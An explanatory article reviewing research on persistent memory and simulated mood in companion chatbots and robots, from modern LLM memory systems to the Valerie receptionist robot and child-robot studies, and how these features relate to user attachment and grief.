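# Memory and simulated mood in companion robots and chatbots, and the attachments people form to them

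## What memory and mood mean in a companion machine

A companion machine is a robot or chatbot that people use for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, a confidant, a partner or something like a pet. People have formed such attachments for as long as there have been chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT released ELIZA, a program that mirrored its users' sentences back at them, and his students' attachment to it startled him (Cheong, 2026, *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*). Robots with names and personalities followed in offices and homes in the 2000s, and companion apps such as Replika in the late 2010s. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 220 million companion-app downloads by July 2025. Many people use a general-purpose chatbot instead. Of the 474 Chinese users in that study who called their AI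 a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member, 73% mainly used one.

Companion robots and chatbots often have persistent memory and simulated mood. Persistent memory is information about a user that the system keeps after one conversation and uses in later ones. Simulated mood is a display of feeling, whether or not the machine feels anything. Both plausibly strengthen the user's attachment. Designers can switch off either feature and legislatures can restrict either one, so it matters what effect each has. Those separate effects are hard to determine, partly because of how the machines work.

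### How a chatbot remembers a sick sister

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and today's companion apps, writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those predictions, and talking to a user does not change them. Ohrimenko (2026) points out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that the model has no persistent state on its own. The software must therefore include any information about a particular person in the prompt, the text it gives the model before each reply. The context window limits how much text the model can use at once, and Ohrimenko puts that limit at 400,000 to a million tokens for recent models.

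Suppose a user writes on Monday that her sister Maya is in hospital with pneumonia. The companion needs no memory system for the rest of that conversation, because the software sends the whole exchange back to the model with every new message. If the user opens a new conversation on Thursday and the software sends only the new message, the model receives no information about Maya.

The simplest way to give a companion machine memory is to send the model everything the user has ever written. *MemOps* (2026), a benchmark for memory in long conversations, notes that computing costs grow with the history and that models make poorer use of distant material, especially in the middle. Designers therefore usually keep something shorter. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a typical arrangement with two stores, one for full conversation logs and one for short facts that a language model extracts from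 them, in which the system searches only the facts.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source memory system of the same name. The software gives a language model the user's latest message and the reply, along with a running summary and the ten messages before them, and uses it to extract facts worth keeping, such as "the user's sister Maya is in hospital with pneumonia". It then fetches the ten stored memories closest in meaning, and the model chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or leave the store unchanged. On Monday, the system adds the fact about Maya. If the user mentions on Tuesday that her fever is down, the system should update the entry. If the user says on Wednesday that Maya has gone home, it should delete the fact that she is in hospital. Otherwise, it may ask on Thursday how her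 hospital stay is going.

Systems also differ in when they save memories. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should forget, ChatGPT may extract memories at each turn and Claude at the end of each session. The *Thinking Ahead* system writes to its store only once every few sessions, so Maya might not be in it by Thursday.

The system then has to put the fact back into a prompt. *PersistBench* describes the simplest method, which many deployed systems use. It places the user's whole set of stored memories, $\mathcal{M}_u$, before the new message $q$, giving the prompt $p = [\mathcal{M}_u \,\|\, q]$. A system can instead fetch only the memories most similar to what the user has just written. That works well if she writes "I'm off to see my sister", but badly if she writes "finally home from work", which has little to do with pneumonia. To ask after Maya unprompted, a companion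 needs either the full list in its prompt or a ranking based on more than similarity.

To the user, the question on Thursday can feel like evidence that somebody has had Maya in mind since Monday, although the fact was only stored in a database. Cheong calls the persona that appears across sessions "an engineered effect rather than a stable developmental identity". As a result, a company can replace the model and keep the stored facts, or erase the facts and keep the model. In either case, the user may feel that the companion is no longer the same individual, an experience called identity discontinuity.

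Deletion is harder than storage. Say the user regrets mentioning Maya and removes Monday's message. The companion's reply to it, "I hope the pneumonia clears up soon", is still in the log. Ohrimenko demonstrated leaks of this kind in commercial chatbots. In Gemini, information survived in replies after the user had deleted the prompts behind them; in Copilot, a fact erased from the saved memories came back from the chat history; and ChatGPT repeated a fact after a request to forget it. Her remedy is to treat every message that the model wrote with message $m$ in its context as possibly containing $m$, and so on down the line:

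$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \,\in\, \mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

Here $\mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)$ is the set of replies written with $m$ in view, and proper deletion removes all of $\mathrm{Dep}(m)$. If a companion's software always includes recent messages in the prompt, each reply depends on the ones before it. Under this strict definition, deleting one sentence about Maya can then mean deleting most of what came after. Ohrimenko's own system limits this loss by including only the most relevant messages and recording which messages each reply drew on.

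### Where the feeling comes from

A companion can display feeling in two ways. In the first, the software stores a mood as data. Valerie, a robot receptionist, had a stored mood in the 2000s, long before language models. Qin, Huang and colleagues built and tested a current example, Auri, a companion on a messaging platform (*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling*, 2026). Auri's state includes numbers for its energy, for how pleasant its feeling is, and for how excited or calm that feeling is. Auri also has a simulated daily life of study, meals and concerts. When a tiring activity lowers the energy number, the software adds a label such as "tired" to the prompt, and the language model writes in a more subdued tone. A simulated night's rest raises the number again.

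*Sentipolis* (2026), a system for simulating groups of characters, works similarly. It converts a numerical state into the nearest emotion word, has a model write a vivid paragraph around that word, and inserts the paragraph into the prompt. Stored mood therefore reaches the model as text in the prompt, just as stored facts do. *Sentipolis* expressly does not claim that the underlying model has absorbed the emotion.

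A stored state adds inertia. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) compared an agent whose affect carried over from turn to turn with one that recalculated it each turn. After hostile input, the first agent recovered along a coherent path. The second did not recover this way, and its earlier states had no influence on its later ones.

The second way needs no stored mood. A language model trained on human writing can produce worried or affectionate sentences because they fit the conversation. Such a model can also have internal patterns of activity tied to particular emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and extracted a pattern for each one. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern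 while the model read a description of an activity raised its preference for that activity, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it. The patterns thus affect behaviour, though the researchers stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

The patterns do not amount to a lasting mood, however. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the company's plain-language summary of the same research, describes them as "local", meaning that they follow whatever emotion matters to the current text. While Claude writes a story, they may track a character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotional state held in persistent neural activity. The model can keep up a consistent feeling only by drawing on earlier text in its context window.

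If the companion wrote "I'm so worried about Maya" on Monday, the worry lasts as long as that sentence, or some note of it, stays in the prompt. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses shame as its example. A person's shame needs a past that belongs to them and a standing they can lose, but a model can write coherent shame-language without either. "I missed you" is an even plainer case, since it describes a feeling about a period when the model was not processing that conversation. But a saved memory can make a mood seem to last. If the memory system saved the line "the companion was worried about Maya", Thursday's text may well read as though the worry had gone on all week.

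### ZifaMem, a design that joins the two

The overlap shows up clearly in ZifaMem, a memory system for AI companions from July 2026. It stores the companion's persona, the user's preferences and the emotional history of the relationship together. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ZifaMem*, describe four layers: a buffer of recent turns, summaries of sessions, memories of particular episodes, and a consolidated picture of the user. A session summary becomes an episodic memory if its importance reaches 0.5 on a scale up to 1, or if the session had an emotional peak. Maya's pneumonia would probably qualify on both counts. When the user next writes, the system ranks its memories by

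$$\text{score} = 0.35 \times \text{similarity} + 0.30 \times \text{strength} + 0.35 \times \text{importance}$$

where strength depends on age, how often the system has used the memory, its importance and the emotion attached to it. This gets round the trouble with "finally home from work". With invented but reasonable values, the memory of Maya might have similarity 0.1, strength 0.8 and importance 0.9, for a score of 0.59. A note about the user's bus route, with 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, gets about 0.41. Maya comes first although the message had nothing to do with her.

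Fang and colleagues tested the design on recorded dialogues with several language models, and had another model grade the replies. Structured memory raised the average score for emotional intelligence by 0.42 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.60), from 3.70 for a version given the full raw history. They also tried adding a stored companion mood. Without structured memory, its effect depended on the model. It helped Claude stay in line with a persona but made Gemini's replies less emotionally intelligent. With structured memory, the mood gave no measurable gain on any of five measures. The researchers suggest that the memories already contained what a model needs to find the right tone.

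This is the most direct comparison of memory and stored mood among current designs. It deserves some weight, particularly because several of the researchers work for the company that makes ZifaMem and had no obvious reason to want a null result. But I don't think it shows that mood does nothing for users.

The study involved no users, so it provides no evidence about attachment. The mood software also failed the team's own technical checks, partly because its numbers too often stuck at their limits. For emotional intelligence on Claude, the interval runs from a loss of 0.40 to a gain of 0.14, which is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

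In the same tests, adding ZifaMem to Gemini made the model ten percentage points worse at telling fiction from reality. Memory can cause this confusion when a summary leaves out that a scene was role-play and keeps its contents as though they had happened.

### Trust, attachment, dependence and grief

Discussions of companion machines often fail to distinguish four reactions to them. One is trust, a willingness to rely on the companion or confide in it when doing so could turn out badly. Researchers can measure trust by asking people to rate the machine's reliability and honesty, or by observing whether they follow its advice and what they disclose to it. Trust does not require a bond. Many people rely on a navigation app but would not miss it if they switched to a better one.

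Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to the companion and is distressed by separation. Some questionnaires adapt scales for human relationships. One of these, by Yang and Oshio, scores anxiety and avoidance towards an AI. Chen and colleagues based their Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) on users' own accounts. They interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to a conversational AI, wrote statements based on the interviews, and had 673 Chinese users rate them from 1 to 5. The inventory has 20 items, five each on emotional realism (the sense that the bond is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

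The separation items are the most relevant to memory. In one, users rate whether they would "feel heartbroken if the AI could not recognize me" after a system update. In another, they rate whether the AI's disappearance would feel like losing an important person. Five of the 52 people interviewed compared memory deletion to a breakup or to the loss of an important relationship, but the word "breakup" does not appear in the final items. Other items concern the feelings the AI displays. Users rate how nervous they get when the AI acts as if it will leave them, and whether "When the AI becomes emotional, I will try to comfort it" is true of them. Because the separation group contains both kinds of item, a researcher cannot tell from a high score on it which feature the user is reacting to.

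The scale separates users sensibly. People who saw their AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who saw it as a confidant averaged 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17. Scores also correlated more strongly with the share of conversation that was emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent (0.27). The study has weaknesses, since the respondents were young (23 on average) and answered only once, and many items ask how people think they would feel. The team also dropped every reverse-worded item because those items clustered together statistically, so someone who tends to agree with statements will score high throughout.

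Dependence is reliance that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other sources of support. The HAABI does not measure it. An item about being deeply emotionally dependent on the AI appeared in an early draft but not among the final 20, none of which covers whether the user has tried to cut down or sees less of friends. A strong bond does not by itself indicate harm, since HAABI scores rose with users' reports that the AI gave their lives meaning and optimism (a correlation of 0.53). Evidence of dependence requires other sources, such as questions about failed attempts to stop, usage logs, and measures of contact with other people before and after use.

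Grief follows an actual loss. Researchers mostly study it through interviews and what users write after a shutdown or an update, and they can also adapt bereavement questionnaires. One of Chen and colleagues' interviewees logged in on a new phone and found that the AI had no record of their conversations. The interviewee said it felt "like losing a close friend I'd known for years". Friends and relatives may not see what there is to mourn. Psychologists use the term "disenfranchised grief" for grief that others do not recognise as legitimate.

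### Why one session is not enough

The novelty effect is the early interest people take in a machine because it is new. This interest fades with repeated use, so a study that lasts one session takes place when that interest is strongest. Such a study also cannot test persistent memory, which by definition has no effect until a later conversation, and it gives attachment no time to form. Sometimes the machine itself also changes over time. Casio advertises its robot pet Moflin as having "limited emotions" on day 1, attachment beginning by day 25 and a clear range of emotions by day 50, so someone who tried it for one afternoon in a laboratory would see only the first stage.

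In longer studies, ratings drift even when the companion stays the same, and this drift can be mistaken for an effect of simulated mood. In the main part of the Auri trial, 54 students used the companion for two weeks. One group had Auri without its emotional module in the first week and the full version in the second, and its members' ratings of how they felt after a conversation rose from 3.20 to 3.93 out of 5. Another group had the full version throughout, and its ratings rose almost as much, from 3.17 to 3.83. Qin and colleagues found no reliable differences between the groups on this measure. Ratings rose over time in this trial, perhaps because the students became familiar with Auri, but they might fall over months of use.

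A second part of the trial came closer to separating the effects of memory and mood. Another 42 students tried both the full Auri and a plain version that remembered facts between sessions but had no emotional state. They reported feeling somewhat better after talking to the full version (3.67 against 3.24). But they used the full version for five days and the plain one for only two, and the full version also had a simulated daily life to share, so the simulated mood may account for all, some or none of the difference.

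Separating the effects of memory and mood would require an experiment with four groups of users, with each feature switched on or off, over weeks or months. Commercial companions rarely allow this comparison, because one sentence usually conveys both. "How is Maya? I've been worried" recalls a fact and displays a feeling, and without the fact there would be nothing to worry about. The effects are also hard to separate when users lose a companion. The interviewee with the new phone mourned an AI that had remembered their preferences and been "tailored to my personality", and lost both at once.

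## Valerie, a receptionist robot with moods

In November 2003, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh installed a robot receptionist named Valerie near the main entrance of its Robotics Institute. For nine weeks, researchers varied the robot's manner from day to day among happy, sad and neutral, and measured how long people talked to it. Valerie's software stored almost nothing about most visitors, so the experiment comes close to testing simulated mood without persistent memory.

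### A life story on a timetable

Valerie's face was a cartoonlike drawing on a 15-inch monitor. A motorised mount turned the monitor towards people, and a laser scanner tracked them as they moved around the booth. *Believable Robot Characters* (Simmons, Makatchev and colleagues, 2011) describes how visitors typed and the robot answered aloud in a synthetic voice. It could find a person's office, give directions and report the weather. The software compared visitors' words with hand-written patterns and failed to interpret about a quarter of what they typed.

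Staff and students from the university's School of Drama also wrote a life story for the robot. Carnegie Mellon's *Meet Valerie*, a profile from the robot's early days, mentions a psychiatrist, a parental adviser known as the "motherboard", hopes of becoming a lounge singer and a dislike of dating vacuum cleaners. Passers-by could overhear Valerie discussing some of this in simulated phone calls.

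Valerie's story advanced with the calendar. The writers usually produced a full year of dialogue at once, with three or four plots that each built to a climax. The software stored each fact about her with the range of dates when it was true. If a visitor asked who Valerie's boyfriend was, the software checked the current date and played the matching line, so the answer could be different in November, January and April. If the script had a romantic date planned for Saturday, the robot might start talking about it on Wednesday, excited and nervous, and say something different the week after.

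Regular visitors therefore had a reason to come back, and the software needed no information about them. Everyone who asked Valerie on the same day got the same instalment of her story. The continuity came entirely from her character, rather than from a persistent memory of the user like some chatbots have.

The robot could recognise visitors only if they swiped an ID card, which let it call them by name. According to *Meet Valerie*, the team was also working on "the ability to remember people". Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2010), in *Receptionist or Information Kiosk*, found that people rarely swiped their cards at the same booth a few years later, so the robot could not recognise most visitors. When someone typed "I love you", it displayed happiness and replied, "But, you don't even know me."

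### Frequent visits, short conversations

*Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* (Gockley and colleagues, 2005) covers nine months of Valerie's use. Many visitors kept talking to the robot daily, but few of the conversations lasted long. It is harder to say who the visitors were, because robots in public places usually produce logs without demographic data, as Simmons and colleagues point out, and interviews would have disturbed the behaviour the team wanted to observe.

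There are more detailed figures for Tank, the character that replaced Valerie in October 2005. Tank had a new face, voice and story, including a past at NASA and the CIA, but ran on the same hardware and most of the same software. Lee and colleagues analysed 1,180 conversations with Tank from March and April 2008. There were about 43 a day, and on average each lasted 55 seconds and included four typed messages from the visitor. Between January 2009 and June 2011 the average was 27.5 conversations a day, which Simmons and colleagues describe as the level after the novelty had worn off. The two counts cover different parts of the year, so fading novelty may not explain the whole drop. People were still using the booth more than five years after it opened.

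Visitors mostly did not talk about themselves. In a sample of 197 conversations from one week in March 2008, 31% included questions or remarks about the robot, about as many as asked where to find a person or place. Only 3.6% included anything about the visitor, so even a good memory system would have had little personal information to store.

The sample also suggests that the robot had two fairly separate groups of users, since only 6.6% of conversations combined a request for information with talk about the character. Lee and colleagues found a similar divide in the first thing people typed to Tank. Half of the visitors began with a greeting, and their conversations averaged 78 seconds and 5.5 turns, compared with 31 seconds and 3.2 turns for the others. The greeters were also more polite, more interested in the robot's stories and more willing to talk about themselves. Tank responded to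 first messages in the same way whether or not they contained a greeting, so much of this difference probably came from the visitors themselves.

### Emotion, mood and attitude

The software that produced Valerie's feelings separated immediate emotions, an overall mood, and long-term attitudes to individual visitors. *Modeling Affect in Socially Interactive Robots* (Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi, 2006) first set out the design, and *Affective Social Robots* (Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons, 2010) gave a fuller account with evidence from users.

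Each emotion lasted only as long as the line of dialogue it accompanied. The developers tagged lines with joy, sadness, anger or disgust (which served as frustration), and Valerie's face changed to match. For instance, if Valerie could not understand a message, she looked frustrated while saying so.

Moods lasted longer than emotions and came mainly from the robot's life story. Each mood was positive or negative and varied in intensity. The mood attached to an event grew exponentially as the event approached, peaked when it happened and then faded exponentially. The software added together the effects of overlapping events. It also strengthened emotions that matched the mood and weakened those that did not, so a compliment produced a bigger smile on a good day than on a bad one. Admiration from visitors improved a mood that was already positive, and swearing at the robot lowered any mood.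 Without further emotional exchanges, the mood then drifted back to the baseline that the story set for that day.

Each of Valerie's attitudes was specific to one visitor. *Robot Emotions*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides that covers the project, defines an attitude as an "amalgamation of emotions experienced with a particular person or thing".

A small example shows how mood and attitude can come apart. All of its numbers are invented, and so is its rule for updating attitudes. Suppose that both run from −1 to 1, that nothing is happening in the story, so the baseline mood is 0, and that a disturbance in mood halves every hour. After $t$ hours, a mood that started at $m_0$ is

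$$m(t) = m_0 \times 2^{-t}$$

At nine on Monday morning a visitor, Dan, swears at the robot, which lowers its mood to −0.6. By ten the mood is −0.3, and by noon it is −0.075. Someone who arrives after lunch sees an almost neutral face.

The attitude to Dan changes only when Dan visits. Each time, it moves a fifth of the way towards the emotion $e$ that he provokes:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,(e - a_{\text{old}})$$

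If Dan is rude on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with $e = -0.8$ each time, the robot's attitude toward him goes from 0 to −0.16, then −0.29, then −0.39. On Thursday he apologises and pays the robot a compliment, with $e = 0.8$. The robot may smile at him, but the attitude rises only to −0.15. If Dan stays away for a month, the attitude is still −0.15 when he returns.

An attitude in this sense is a form of persistent memory. The software has to recognise Dan and keep a record of him, even if that record is a single number and contains no facts about him. A mood doesn't require the software to recognise or remember anyone. Few people swiped cards, so the software had little chance to build up attitudes or act on them, and the published experiments tested only emotion and mood.

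### Nine weeks of happy, sad and neutral days

The 2010 paper draws on two studies. The first was a web survey to check whether people could read the robot's face. According to the Georgia Tech slides, more than 100 people took part and could accurately identify the basic emotions from its expressions.

The second was the nine-week experiment, which Kirby, Forlizzi and Simmons (2006) had first reported four years earlier in *Interactions with a Moody Robot*. The robot ran for eight hours a day, five days a week, and showed one mood all day. On sad days, Valerie looked away from the visitor or seemed to sigh. On neutral days, it either smiled and nodded once or glanced away briefly. On happy days, it smiled more widely and nodded, or bounced its head from side to side. Although the changes were small, the 120 questionnaires showed that visitors could tell the moods apart and found the happy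 robot more natural and easier to understand.

The researchers measured the length of each conversation by the number of turns the visitor took, and analysed busy and quiet weeks separately. Simmons and colleagues give the averages:

| Displayed mood | Turns per conversation, quiet weeks | Turns per conversation, busy weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 3.49 | 3.92 |
| Neutral | 4.19 | 3.33 |
| Sad | 3.74 | 3.79 |

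In busy weeks people talked longer to a happy or sad robot than to a neutral one (p = 0.05), but in quiet weeks they talked longer to the neutral robot (p = 0.03). The happy and sad moods did not differ significantly in either period, so the effect depended on whether the robot displayed a marked mood at all.

Simmons and colleagues suggest that the mix of visitors may explain the difference. Busy weeks probably brought more first-time visitors, who may have found a moody robot more interesting. Quiet weeks probably had a larger share of regulars, who may have felt they had more in common with a moody robot and so needed fewer words to converse with it.

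There are reasons to be cautious about the result. The effect was about half a turn in each direction, while the gap between visitors who greeted Tank and those who did not was about four times as large. Based on the test statistics, mood accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in length. The finding also depends entirely on the split between busy and quiet weeks, since a simple average of the two figures gives between 3.7 and 3.8 turns for all three moods.

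The evidence is probably also weaker than the statistics suggest. The published tests appear to treat roughly 2,660 conversations as independent (the Georgia Tech slides give the total only as "over 1,600"). But the robot had one mood per day, and nine weeks contain only about 45 working days. Splitting those days among three moods and two levels of traffic leaves seven or eight for each average in the table. An open day or a spell of bad weather could have shifted one of those averages by half a turn. Regulars also contributed many conversations each, which further reduces the amount of independent evidence.

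The experiment changed more than Valerie's face, because the team coordinated each day's mood with the story line for consistency. On a sad day she might have had a sad story to tell as well as a sad face, and a visitor who stayed longer may have wanted to hear what had happened. This is a milder version of the problem with "How is Maya? I've been worried".

One of the robot's scripted lines shows how easily text can create an unintended mood. The writers meant Valerie to be naive, slightly neurotic and very pleasant. But one of its replies to messages the software could not understand began, "Look, I can give you directions, or sing you a song", and ended by telling the visitor that it could not help with anything else. People heard this as snide or even hostile. Because the robot failed to understand so many messages, the line came up often and tended to dominate their impression of the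 character. That impression did not come from the robot's stored mood. A regulator who looked only for a stored emotional state in a companion's software would likewise miss much of what users take to be its feelings.

Other small changes in wording affected how people behaved. Simmons and colleagues report that in a later experiment, the robot sometimes added "Thanks for stopping by" to its greeting. Visitors who heard this phrase, which involved no memory and almost no mood, were more likely to thank the robot and to say goodbye.

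### Length of conversation and attachment

The mood experiment modestly supports the idea that displayed mood can change what people do. The Georgia Tech slides conclude that the mood's effect on the interaction is "hard to pinpoint even in a very large study", which seems fair. The experiment is even weaker evidence about attachment, because conversations can be long or short for several reasons.

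If the researchers' explanation is right, newcomers talked for longer out of curiosity, while regulars talked for less time because they felt more at ease. A shorter conversation could then indicate a closer relationship. But regulars might equally have left sooner because they found the moods tiresome. To distinguish between these explanations, the team would have needed to follow the same people across happy, sad and neutral days and ask them about the robot. The number of turns does not show whether anyone sought the robot out or would have missed it.

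A long deployment also doesn't guarantee that the same people use the robot repeatedly. *Long-term interactions with social robots*, a review of 120 studies by Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, counted a study as long-term only if the same users met the robot in more than three sessions. Many of Valerie's regulars must have passed that threshold, but the mood analysis grouped conversations by day and traffic and did not follow individuals, so it cannot show whether anyone's response to the moods changed over repeated visits.

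Simmons and colleagues write that many users came back to follow the robots' stories and that some became "quite emotionally attached", though they describe this as anecdotal. The logs also contain marriage proposals, but many of these were presumably jokes, made in a lobby with friends watching. If the anecdotes are right, the unfolding story probably mattered at least as much as the robots' facial expressions, because it gave people a reason to return, which a fixed mood or a good memory for names would not have done by itself.

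Valerie's setting limits how far these findings apply to today's companions. Her visitors were mostly on their way somewhere else, and they typed where others could see them. Lee and colleagues note that people in public care about how they appear to others and may feel nervous or embarrassed talking to a robot. Someone who talks to a chatbot alone every evening has no audience and may bring up loneliness or a sister in hospital, subjects hardly anyone discussed with Valerie.

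A display of need may also be harder to ignore in private. Kirby and colleagues gave "I want to be comforted" as an example of what an emotional expression can convey. A visitor who got that impression from Valerie's sad face could smile and walk on to a meeting. Walking away is probably harder when a chatbot expresses the same need in a private conversation, especially after months of daily use.

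## Robots and software agents that remember earlier meetings

Valerie had moods but knew almost nothing about most of her visitors. Other researchers have tested memory instead, by building two versions of a robot or on-screen character, letting only one refer back to earlier meetings, and comparing how people responded. People often warmed more to the version with a memory, though sometimes only after several meetings. In most of these studies, that version also differed in some other way, for example by being friendlier or talking more.

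### Laura: a stronger bond but no extra exercise

In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard (2005) describe giving 101 people a month-long exercise programme and assigning them at random to three groups. One group recorded their daily activity, saw charts of their progress and read advice on walking. The other two groups did the same and also talked for about ten minutes a day to Laura, an animated adviser on their home computers.

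Laura spoke in a synthetic voice, and users replied by choosing phrases from a menu. The researchers had scripted the dialogue, but the software saved some of the users' answers and used them later. If a user mentioned that she liked to exercise with a friend, Laura could ask about it another day.

One group met a businesslike Laura, while the other met a version with eight "relational" behaviours, which were intended to build a bond. This Laura made small talk, expressed sympathy, joked, used friendlier forms of address and less formal requests, gestured more and appeared closer on the screen, and checked how she and the user were getting on. She also used "continuity behaviours", which bridge the time between meetings, such as asking when they would next talk.

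Memory was only part of one of the eight behaviours, since Laura needed no stored facts to ask about the next meeting. The system also kept records on all three groups, since everyone saw charts of their past activity. The trial can show whether the behaviours worked as a whole, but not whether the memory, the jokes or the sympathy was responsible.

The package did improve the relationship. At the end of the month, users of the friendlier Laura liked her more (5.21 against 4.61 out of 7) and were keener to continue working with her (2.52 against 2.04 out of 4). They remained keener than the other group two weeks after the programme ended. In the final session, users could choose between "Bye" and "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" from a menu. In the friendlier Laura's group, 69% chose the sentimental farewell, compared with 35% in the other group.

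Bickmore and Picard also adapted a questionnaire that psychotherapists use to measure how well they and their clients work together. Participants rated their bond with the friendlier Laura higher (4.64 against 4.33 out of 7 on day 27), but their answers about shared tasks and goals showed no reliable difference. The bond result is somewhat doubtful, much more so than the farewell result. The paper gives a test statistic of 2.26 for day 27, but a standard t-test on its published averages and spreads gives about 1.2, which would not be significant.

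None of this led to more exercise. All three groups became more active during the month and less active in the two weeks after it, with no reliable difference between the two Lauras. In a separate analysis of the participants who had been least active at the start, those who talked to either Laura met the target of 30 minutes' activity on an average of 5.66 days in the final week, compared with 3.36 for those without an adviser. Having an adviser to report to may have helped these people, but there is no sign that the adviser's friendliness did. Bickmore and Picard suggest that a bond may not change behaviour unless the adviser and the user also agree more closely on tasks and goals. The trial may also have been too small to detect a difference.

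Laura became predictable despite her memory. Most of the users the researchers interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point in the month, and a few said this made them less motivated to exercise. One user had tried hard at first but said, "towards the end I could tell what she was going to say".

### Friendly robots with and without a memory

Snackbot, a wheeled robot four and a half feet tall, delivered fruit, chocolate and cookies to offices at Carnegie Mellon in 2011. Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues (2012), in *Personalization in HRI*, compared two sociable versions of the robot, so their experiment is a closer test of memory than Laura's trial.

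The 21 participants used the service for up to two months and met the robot nine times on average. For roughly the first four meetings, the robot made the same small talk with everyone about the weather, holidays and baseball. After that, it added remarks from its records for nine participants and continued with general small talk for the other twelve. The records covered which snacks people had ordered, when they had been out, and how often the robot had broken down in front of them. They did not include anything people had said to the robot, because the researchers thought recording this was unrealistic with the language technology of the time. A hidden operator chose each line from a script.

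The people who met the version with records made more unprompted remarks about themselves over time, from an average of 0.26 per meeting in the first period to 0.68 in the second, when the other group averaged 0.25. These people also complimented the robot more often and gave it more presents, including a battery.

People who heard personalised remarks also cooperated more. Towards the end, the robot asked each person to suggest stops for a building tour, to join it in a neck stretch, and to accept a mystery snack instead of the one they had ordered. On a standardised score for all three requests, the group with personalised remarks averaged 0.49 and the other group −0.45. When asked about the tour, one participant in the other group replied "Snackbot, let's not be ridiculous" and asked for the snack.

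Memory made no reliable difference to satisfaction with the service (6.05 out of 7 with it and 6.22 without) or to willingness to continue (6.40 and 6.53). These scores left little room for improvement, perhaps because the snacks were free. People felt much closer to the robot when it had memory (4.72 out of 7, against 3.08 without), but with so few people the difference was only marginally significant.

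Because neighbours could overhear the robot, Lee and colleagues assigned whole hallways to either the version that used its records or the version that didn't. There were only ten hallways, so one sociable hallway could have shifted the results. The robot also took one or two more turns per conversation when it used its records, so it may have done better partly because it talked more.

The experiment also did not separate memory from displayed feeling. In one of the personalised lines, the robot began "I missed you during my snack deliveries", gave the number of missed visits, and said how glad it was to see the person again. Like "How is Maya? I've been worried", this line combines memory with displayed feeling. In another, the robot counted its past breakdowns and apologised for them. People may have responded to the remembered details, to the apparent affection or contrition, or to both.

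In *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations*, a Disney Research study, Leite, Pereira and Lehman (2017) tried to keep the topics of conversation the same with and without memory. The 67 children, aged 4 to 10, had four short conversations with a robot called PIPER during one hour of play. Between conversations they told a story, played a video game and helped characters solve problems. A hidden operator interpreted what the children said.

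One version of PIPER kept no information between conversations and had to ask each time which activity the child had just done. A second version greeted the child with "you're back" and referred to things they had already discussed. A third also volunteered opinions that matched the child's own, such as hoping that a favourite superhero was in the story. It could do this because the researchers had given it the children's choices and ratings from the games, which the children had never told it directly.

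Children in all three groups liked PIPER slightly more after the last conversation than after the first (4.54 against 4.34 out of 5). Overall, memory did not reliably affect this increase or how friendly the children found the robot. The effect seemed to depend on age. Among the 4- to 6-year-olds, liking rose only for the version without memory, from 4.14 to 4.64. Among the 7- to 10-year-olds, it rose most for the version that volunteered opinions, from 3.91 to 4.46.

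Leite and colleagues suggest that younger children prefer simple questions and may not notice small signs of familiarity. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, in which scores that start low by chance tend to rise on a second measurement. In each age group, the largest gain came in the condition with the lowest starting score, although the first conversation was almost identical for everyone. By the end, the older children who had met the opinionated PIPER liked it slightly less than those who had met the version without memory (4.46 against 4.62).

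The children also awarded stickers to the robots they had met that day. PIPER got the "smartest robot" sticker from 9 of 22 children when it had no memory, 13 of 22 when it had memory, and 16 of 22 when it also volunteered opinions. Leite and colleagues report this difference as significant, but the usual calculation from their test statistic gives p = 0.07. Stickers for the most fun robot, the best teacher and the overall favourite showed no reliable difference.

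The novelty effect was visible even within the hour, as the share of key moments at which children showed pleasure fell from 48% in the second conversation to 24% in the fourth. In the fourth, the opinionated PIPER guessed which activity the child had liked best. Children showed pleasure at 36% of that conversation's key moments with this version, compared with 16% for the version with ordinary memory and 21% for the version with none. Only the difference between the two versions with memory was significant. The ordinary version had gathered similar information but was not designed to guess, so the children may have responded more to a well-chosen use of memory than to memory itself.

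### Differences that appeared at the fifth meeting

An hour is too short to test whether a robot's memory keeps people interested once they are used to the robot. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022), in *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, followed 46 Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged 8 to 10, through five meetings over two months. The robot, Hero, talked with each child one-on-one for about 15 minutes per meeting, and no hidden operator controlled it.

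All the children heard a continuing story in which Hero trained for the Robot Olympics, so both groups had a reason to come back, as Valerie's regulars did. With 24 children, Hero drew on what they had told it. It used their names, mentioned their favourite animals and foods, chose topics that matched their interests, and kept to decisions they had made in the story. It also greeted each child with a "secret handshake", a short dance the two had invented together. Hero greeted the other 22 with a wave and used general lines of the same length. For example, it might mention having learned about dogs, where the personalised version would mention sheep to a child who loved them. The conversations lasted equally long in both groups, so extra talk cannot explain the results, though it might explain Snackbot's.

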